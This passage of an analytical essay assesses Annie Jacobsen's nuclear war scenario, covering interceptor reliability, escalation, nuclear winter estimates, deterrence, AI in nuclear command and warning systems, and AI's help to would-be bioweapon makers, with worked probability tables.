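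Huessy thinks a president would more likely fire a missile from a submarine in the Pacific, and that North Korea would then stop. He has no better evidence for this ending than Jacobsen has for hers, and it assumes that a leader reckless enough to bomb Washington would become cautious half an hour later. His criticism of her terminology is stronger. She told 80,000 Hours that "escalate to deescalate" was semi-official Pentagon language for a crushing reply. Huessy points out that General Hyten used the phrase to describe a Russian strategy of threatening limited nuclear use to make Washington abandon an ally.

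Collina, who wants to scrap the ICBMs, agrees with Huessy that submarines could carry out the strike. He would have the president leave Washington first and decide once more information had arrived. But he answers the objection that real planners would never send ICBMs over Russia by saying that people make bad decisions all the time, especially in a crisis, and that this may be exactly Jacobsen's point.

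### Four interceptors, four misses

Jacobsen says interceptors hit about half the time in tests, but in her scenario all four miss. If each had a 50 percent chance of hitting and the shots were independent, all four would miss about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴). Cowen asked for her betting odds on a single missile and offered 20 percent as his own. She declined to give a number, saying "it's all or nothing". She added that several former commanders at NORAD, which watches for attacks on North America, had not disputed her version.

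The success rate in tests depends on which systems are counted. Huessy's figure of nearly 84 percent covers every missile defense system the United States has deployed, including those for slower missiles with shorter ranges. For the system that would defend Washington, the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. The table applies the same calculation to each figure.

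| Chance that each interceptor hits | Chance that at least one of four hits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 99.9% | Huessy's figure for all systems |
| 55% | 96% | American Physical Society, 11 hits in 20 tests |
| 50% | 94% | Jacobsen's test figure |
| 16% | 50% | The point at which four misses become an even bet |
| 5% | 19% | Close to what Cowen's 20 percent implies |

Jacobsen's outcome is therefore likely only if each interceptor does far worse in war than in tests, or if something makes them all fail together. The physicists give reasons to expect both. The Pentagon scripted its tests, and in every successful one it timed the launch so that the sun lit the target against a dark sky. When it included decoys, it made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM.

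Decoys are the most obvious shared cause of failure. In space, a light balloon travels like a heavy warhead, and if the defense picks the wrong object, all four interceptors chase it. If commanders instead shoot at every object they cannot identify, the physicists expect them to fire four or five interceptors at each, so the whole stock of 44 would cover at most 11 objects. A radar fault or a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could also make every shot fail at once. The Pentagon has tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors. If anything, Jacobsen slightly overstated the system's abilities when she told Cowen that it has "shoot-look-shoot" technology, because the physicists call the ability to fire, check the result and fire again an untested aspiration.

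But her scenario is also the one in which the defense has its best chance. The physicists accept that the system may have some capability against a single missile with simple decoys once it has its planned new interceptors. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has already demonstrated such a capability. Four misses are therefore plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that they should be expected.

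The Missile Defense Agency is much more confident in its interceptors. In October 2025, it wrote an internal memo disputing the plot of Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, in which interceptors fail to save Chicago, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over 'A House of Dynamite' Doomsday Scenario* (2025). A letter from Senator Markey's office quotes the memo's claim of a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* points out that the agency ran only three tests in that decade. A system that hits 55 percent of the time would succeed in all three tests about one time in six.

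Commanders' statements are also weak evidence that missile defenses work. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) quotes General Glen VanHerck of Northern Command as "confident in our capabilities" against North Korea, but he would want North Korea to believe that whether or not the defenses worked. An unannounced test against realistic decoys would be much better evidence.

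Cowen and Huessy also bring up Israel's Iron Dome, which has shot down most of the rockets it has aimed at. Jacobsen told Cowen this was the "wrong science", and specialists agree with her. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*, success against short-range rockets is no evidence that a shield over the United States would work.

### Does any nuclear war become a total one?

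Jacobsen told Cowen that once the United States is involved, a nuclear war ends in "total annihilation" however it begins, and that "we know that" from the declassification of Proud Prophet, a 1983 war game. No war game can support a claim that strong, though one can usefully show that a plan for limited war failed when serious people tried it. The players in 1983 were fighting the Soviet Union, not a nuclear-armed North Korea, and they used the plans of the time, when the world's arsenals were growing toward a peak of 70,000 warheads. Even if every version of the game ended the same way, the versions shared designers and rules, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. Repeated games with different players and published rules would be a better test.

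Cowen offered a counterexample in which Pakistan uses nuclear weapons against India. He expected India to destroy something equivalent in return. China would then press Pakistan to stop, and the United States and Russia would press India, until the fighting ended with millions dead. Jacobsen thought such pressure would come before the first launch. She said she would have to think the case through, since her claim covered only wars that the United States joins.

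The Pentagon does not claim to know how to keep a nuclear war small. It acknowledges in its 2024 report that conflicts may escalate along pathways that "may not be well understood or easy to predict". Even Huessy writes that, in the US military's view, "nothing holds" once an enemy brings nuclear weapons into a conventional war. These statements do not prove that every such war becomes total, but they give little reason to be confident that one would stay limited.

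In Jacobsen's story, the war becomes total because Russia misreads the American missiles. For that to happen, Washington has to send ICBMs over Russia instead of relying on submarines, Russian sensors have to get the missiles' number or destination wrong, and Moscow has to fire before anything lands. Huessy accepts the last step because he believes Putin has adopted launch on warning. Early-warning systems have also raised false alarms before. Bennett recalls that in 1983 sunlight reflecting off high clouds led a satellite to report an attack, and Ragland mentions the 1995 scare over a Norwegian rocket, though neither alarm led to a launch.

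Those escapes are only partly reassuring, because in Jacobsen's scenario dozens of real missiles would be in the air. When 80,000 Hours asked about Russia's interpretation of them, she replied, "how could it think anything else?" But in her timeline, Russia detects the missiles eight minutes after a North Korean warhead has destroyed the Pentagon, so Moscow would have good reason to think they were heading for North Korea. The risk is real, but nobody outside the two governments has the data on Russian radars and procedures needed to quantify it.

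### Where five billion deaths come from

The estimate of five billion deaths matches the worst case that Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in 2022. They assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to estimate the loss of sunlight and warmth, then fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. They calculated that within about two years, more than five billion people would not have enough food to survive if countries stopped trading it. Huessy disputes almost everything else in Jacobsen's book, but he repeats its soot figure without challenging it. He gives it as 300 billion pounds, or about 136 million tonnes, which is close to the assumption in the *Nature Food* paper.

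The first assumption matters most. Nobody has observed hundreds of modern cities burning at once, so soot estimates depend on assumptions about how much material in a city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. If much of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, the cooling would be smaller and shorter. The last step is also uncertain, because it depends on whether governments would share food, ration it or change what farmers grow. Five billion deaths is a serious estimate for one very large war under pessimistic assumptions about trade. The estimate does not apply to every war that starts with a North Korean missile, because a war confined to the Korean peninsula would produce far less smoke.

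### Deterrence and disarmament

Huessy defends deterrence on its record. In about 75 years no country has fired a ballistic missile at the United States, and he thinks weakening the system without an equally effective replacement would be a dereliction of duty. Ard, who is much friendlier to Jacobsen, also finds that she has not shown deterrence to be defunct. However, the record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is compatible with a very safe system and with one that is not safe enough. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the world would still have a 47 percent chance of getting through 75 years without one, but a 63 percent chance of having one in any given century.

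Jacobsen told Cowen that movement toward disarmament "makes us all safer". Cowen was not convinced, and said that as countries disarm, some may lose their second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Such a country has to worry about losing everything in a surprise attack, and its enemy may be tempted to try one. Cowen was glad that Israel now had a second-strike capability. Jacobsen replied "yes and no", mentioned submarines, and turned to the broader question of whether more weapons make people safer.

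Blair and colleagues had a better answer, which was to cut deployed American warheads by about two-thirds, retire the ICBMs and keep five submarines carrying 640 warheads in total. Three of the submarines would be at sea at any time, and 40 bombers would stand in reserve in case an enemy learned to find the submarines. Even with such deep cuts, the United States would keep its second strike, and it would no longer have the silos that create pressure to launch quickly. The plan depends on the submarines staying hidden and on communications surviving an attack, and Blair and colleagues considered the communications dangerously weak. The Pentagon rejects so small a force because its guidance still calls for weapons that can destroy an enemy's arsenal. Cowen's objection would return during any further reduction from a few hundred warheads to none, which was Blair's eventual goal.

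Jacobsen and Cowen disagreed about Thomas Schelling, the deterrence theorist who had taught Cowen. Jacobsen read out a 1986 remark in which Schelling said that nuclear war cannot involve rational men, and she thought it showed that he had changed his mind in old age. Cowen thought it was dark humor from someone who still favored having nuclear weapons.

Her main example of a way out was Ronald Reagan. He came to office believing that more weapons meant more safety, she said, then watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. She said this led him to reach out to Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the two began the reductions that took the world from 70,000 warheads to about 12,300. Cowen objected that Reagan had started with a big arms buildup and had negotiated from strength, and Jacobsen agreed. The film may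 well have moved Reagan, but Gorbachev did not take power until 1985, more than a year after the broadcast, and having a Soviet leader who wanted a deal probably mattered at least as much as the film.

Cowen also pointed out that 12,000 warheads are still enough for the war in her book, so he did not feel much safer. Jacobsen answered that "you don't have to go to nuclear zero" and that Reagan and Gorbachev had meant to keep cutting arsenals. She did not say how low the number would have to go. A press critic quoted on Book Marks had already asked what her "Plan B" was.

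## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and biological weapons

Jacobsen has said very little about AI in nuclear command. In *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, people make the launch decisions. Near the end of her three-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman remarked that governments were delegating some decisions about war, including nuclear war, to AI, but then asked whether she hoped humans would settle on other planets. She replied, "I'm all for adventure." Shortly afterward she mentioned AI in passing and said that, with so many new technologies, the danger was growing ever faster, perhaps too fast for the average person to keep up with. Her remedy was to change the human desire to fight. She did not say whether AI should have any part in a launch.

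In her most detailed story about AI in that interview, the police chief of El Segundo, near Los Angeles, asked her to walk around a corner and back toward him. By the time she reached him, a facial-recognition app on his phone had identified her and collected her pictures and personal details. She thought people were now giving away on social media the kind of data the military had once gone out to collect. She left open whether this was good or bad.

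Jacobsen does not say in these interviews that the six-minute window will lead presidents to rely on AI, though one could infer it, since nobody can weigh much evidence in six minutes. When she told Fridman that "speed is not conducive to wisdom", she was talking about military advisers who press a president to strike back.

She has said more about cyberattacks. She asked General Touhill, President Obama's cyber chief, about them and was reassured about the weapons themselves. The bombers, submarines and land-based missiles run on old analog systems, she told Fridman, and "if there's not digital interface, you can't hack into it". Her book deals mostly with what happens to computers and communications after a nuclear explosion. Military bases would run on diesel generators until the fuel ran out.

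The warning system can produce a false alarm without being hacked. Jacobsen told Fridman that a training tape caused William Perry's 1979 false alarm, and that the simulated attack appeared in the bunkers under both the Pentagon and Strategic Command because the two were connected. Old equipment is also only a temporary defense, since the United States is replacing it. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, discusses AI as part of that modernization.

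### Who launches and who advises

Few people argue openly for letting a computer start a nuclear war. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, sees a growing international consensus behind that position and shares it. Keating, a guest on a Lawfare podcast, had asked several former heads of Strategic Command about the idea, and all were adamant about keeping a person in control.

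Keating added that this "isn't really the issue", because AI is spreading through the rest of the nuclear system. It helps identify threats and supports decisions, which can mean anything from sorting data to suggesting a response. The promise Biden and Xi made does not prohibit these uses, because it covers only authorizing and carrying out a launch. It is also hard to verify, since a satellite can count missile silos but cannot show how much of a general's advice came from software. Russia was not a party to the agreement.

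The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) came out of a February 2025 meeting of nuclear and AI specialists. The Future of Life Institute, which had interviewed Jacobsen the year before, funded the meeting. Such meetings matter because public promises to keep the launch decision in human hands leave a large gap. If a president decides alone but the warning, the forecast and the list of options all came from software, the decision is in human hands only in a narrow sense.

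### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which runs the military's commando forces, used a large language model to write an intelligence report. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. This was false, but the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, and Biddle (2026) retold it ten days later in the Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*.

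Biddle contrasts the incident with the public alarm that month about AI systems that might turn on humanity. The model had no aims of its own, and a person was supervising it. Requiring a human to stay in control would not have helped, because a human had already accepted the false report and others had begun to act on it.

Biddle goes too far in suggesting that the episode could have led to human extinction. Seizing a ship would have been a serious act against a nuclear power, but it would have led to the use of nuclear weapons only if China had responded with force and both governments had kept escalating. The AI also had no role in the early-warning system or the launch procedure. The case does show that an AI error in one analyst's work can affect the preparation of a military operation. To judge how likely that is to happen again, one would need to know how many reports of this kind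 analysts write with AI and how many errors their colleagues catch.

### Why most alarms are false

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 10 million days, one would expect one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so any given alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

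If *a* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is *a* / (*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)). The table shows how changing one assumption affects this chance.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
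| AI removes nine in ten false alarms | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| A second, fully independent sensor must agree | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 99.9% |
| The second sensor repeats a tenth of the first one's errors | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| One sensor, during a crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

Even if one sensor were made ten times better, most of its alarms would still be false. Adding a second sensor helps enormously, but only if it fails for different reasons. This is why the US system waits for radar to confirm what a satellite has seen. The 1979 tape is worrying because two bunkers seemed to confirm an attack when both were showing the same mistake. AI could bring that problem back if the same model, or two models trained on the same data, interpreted both the satellite and the radar readings.

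The last row may matter most. An attack is more likely in a crisis, so it is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously then. But leaders have to estimate that likelihood from intelligence, which can be wrong. If a false report like the one about the Chinese ship convinced a president that the daily chance of attack had risen to 1 in 10,000 when it was still 1 in 10 million, he would think an alarm was 91 percent likely to be real. The true figure would still be 1 percent, so he would be badly mistaken even with every sensor working as before.

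A leader's temperament can have the same effect. When Fridman asked about Vladimir Putin, Jacobsen guessed that Putin's career in intelligence had left him with the paranoia that officers need to survive. She also said that he had announced two years earlier that Russia would launch on warning. A suspicious leader with that policy needs less evidence to believe an alarm and has less time to find out that it is false.

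The example probably understates how often sensors give false alarms. One false alarm in 100,000 days is one in about 274 years, but Jacobsen counts half a dozen within about 75 years. People caught them partly because they found an attack implausible and looked for another explanation. A useful AI system would have to do the same.

### Would automatic retaliation deter anyone?

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology and nuclear threats, argued in August 2026 that automated launch could make such threats more credible. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a strike that invites his own country's destruction, but the president's resolve no longer matters if a machine will strike regardless. The argument is in the tradition of Thomas Schelling, who pointed out that a negotiator can gain by giving up the power to back down.

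The Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, is a precedent. Pranay Vaddi, a nuclear policy specialist at Sandia National Laboratories who was speaking for himself, brought it up on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. The Soviet Union built it so that its forces could still retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Such a system could make a crisis safer in one respect, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow his death can wait to see whether anything explodes instead of firing on a warning alone.

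That benefit disappears if the machine itself fires on warning. At the basic example's false-alarm rate, a computer that launched whenever its single sensor gave an alarm would have about a 31 percent chance of starting a war by mistake within a century. The chance of a real attack in the same period is only about 0.4 percent, so even perfect deterrence could not make up for the added danger. Two fully independent sensors would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch to about 0.0004 percent, far below the risk of a real attack, but nobody could be confident enough in their independence to risk a country on it.

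Schwartz and Horowitz may therefore be right about credibility, but that would not be a reason to build the system. If nobody could stop it, the threat would be believable, but a false alarm would be fatal. The threat also works only if the enemy knows about the system and believes that nobody can switch it off, a claim that is hard to prove and probably untrue.

### More time or less

The more practical disagreement is about AI that advises people. Robert Peters, who works on nuclear deterrence, argued in August 2026 that it could help commanders understand escalation. In Jacobsen's scenario, a program might save most of the people who die in the book if it warned the president that Moscow might misread missiles flying over Russia and listed targets that submarines could reach instead. Jacobsen told Fridman that a strike adviser in the Nebraska bunker can now answer a president who asks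 why one target is on the list and another is not. Software might help that adviser answer faster and more fully.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, were more pessimistic in October 2026. They argued that AI advice can speed up escalation and make human errors worse even when a person decides. Slovic's earlier research found that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink as the number rises. A faster estimate of deaths would not change that, and it might make a terrible option look as if experts had studied it properly. Military users of AI can also get into the habit of agreeing with its advice, as the officer approving Project Maven's targets apparently had.

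Both sides can be right, because AI could shorten some parts of the timetable but not others. Software that recognized a launch and alerted the president at once could save most of the roughly three minutes this takes in Jacobsen's scenario, a large gain in a ten-minute submarine attack. But no program can make radar detect a North Korean missile before it rises above the horizon, so a president who heard earlier might just spend longer waiting for proof.

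The president would keep the extra minutes only if others did not shorten the time for a decision. Advisers who received finished strike plans within seconds might expect an answer just as quickly. An enemy who thought American decisions had become faster might speed up its own. The best evidence would come from exercises in which the same officials faced the same crisis with and without AI, and in which some of the alarms and some of the AI's advice were wrong. It would be more useful to measure how often the officials launched by mistake and how long they spent questioning the warning than how quickly they decided.

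AI can also move the decision to before any missile is launched. The New Republic describes a doctrine called "left of launch", named for the period before a launch on a timeline, under which the United States would disrupt an enemy's weapons before they fire. The magazine reports that the military is increasingly building AI into the systems that predict a launch, and that the term seems to have first appeared in public in a 2014 memo. Most of the famous false alarms were about missiles supposedly already in flight, which could be checked because radar would find nothing and no bomb would arrive. A prediction that an enemy will fire tomorrow cannot be checked this way, and if the United States destroys the launcher first, it may never learn whether the prediction was right.

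The doctrine could also frighten the other side into firing early. Russia and North Korea move some of their missiles around on trucks so that American forces cannot target them. Admiral Michael Connor, a former commander of the US submarine force, told Jacobsen that a submarine is harder to find than a grapefruit-sized object in space. If AI became good at finding either the trucks or the submarines, a country that now feels able to wait out an alarm might no longer feel able to. A purely defensive improvement, such as a better filter for false alarms, therefore seems a much safer use of AI than a better way of hunting launchers.

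### *Biological War*

Jacobsen does make a direct claim about AI and biological weapons, the subject of her book *Biological War: A Scenario* (July 2026). The book describes an attack with an engineered form of plague that, she says, Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. In August 2026, she told Geoff Bennett of PBS that former officials she had interviewed about nuclear war had described biological weapons as the "shark in the water". She had also found an unclassified Defense Department document that ranks biological weapons as a close second to nuclear weapons in destructiveness, but calls them "the greatest overall threat" because they are so much easier to obtain.

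She worries most about what happens after an attack. In the Pentagon war games she found, fear of infection always leads to anarchy and insurrection, and she hopes that a better-informed public would panic less. She also takes the government's failure to trace a parasite in the lettuce supply as a sign that it would struggle with a germ whose maker was trying to hide. That comparison is fair but limited. The health department's budget, which she notes is twice the Pentagon's, is weaker evidence about readiness because, as she acknowledged, it includes Medicare and Medicaid.

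On AI, Jacobsen told Bennett that high-ranking officials say a bad actor "in a basement with very little knowledge of biology" can now make a biological weapon. She did not name the officials or describe any test of their claim. James Phillips reviewed the book favorably in The Spectator, but he thinks such a weapon still takes skill and resources beyond those of a lone amateur. Jacobsen's own example supports his view, since the plague in her book came from a Soviet state program that employed tens of thousands of people.

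*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the models may have helped a little, but they did not make beginners competent at laboratory work.

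The trial is good evidence against Jacobsen's claim as it applied to the models of mid-2025, but models have improved greatly since then. AI companies were already worried at the time, and in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background to make such weapons. That meant people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, who know far more than "very little" biology. Phillips is probably still right about the lone amateur, who needs equipment, materials and practical skill as well as advice. The more immediate danger is that AI helps people who already have some training, or a small group with money, to complete steps at which they would once have failed. Repeating the trial with current models, and including people with such training, would show how much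 AI now helps.
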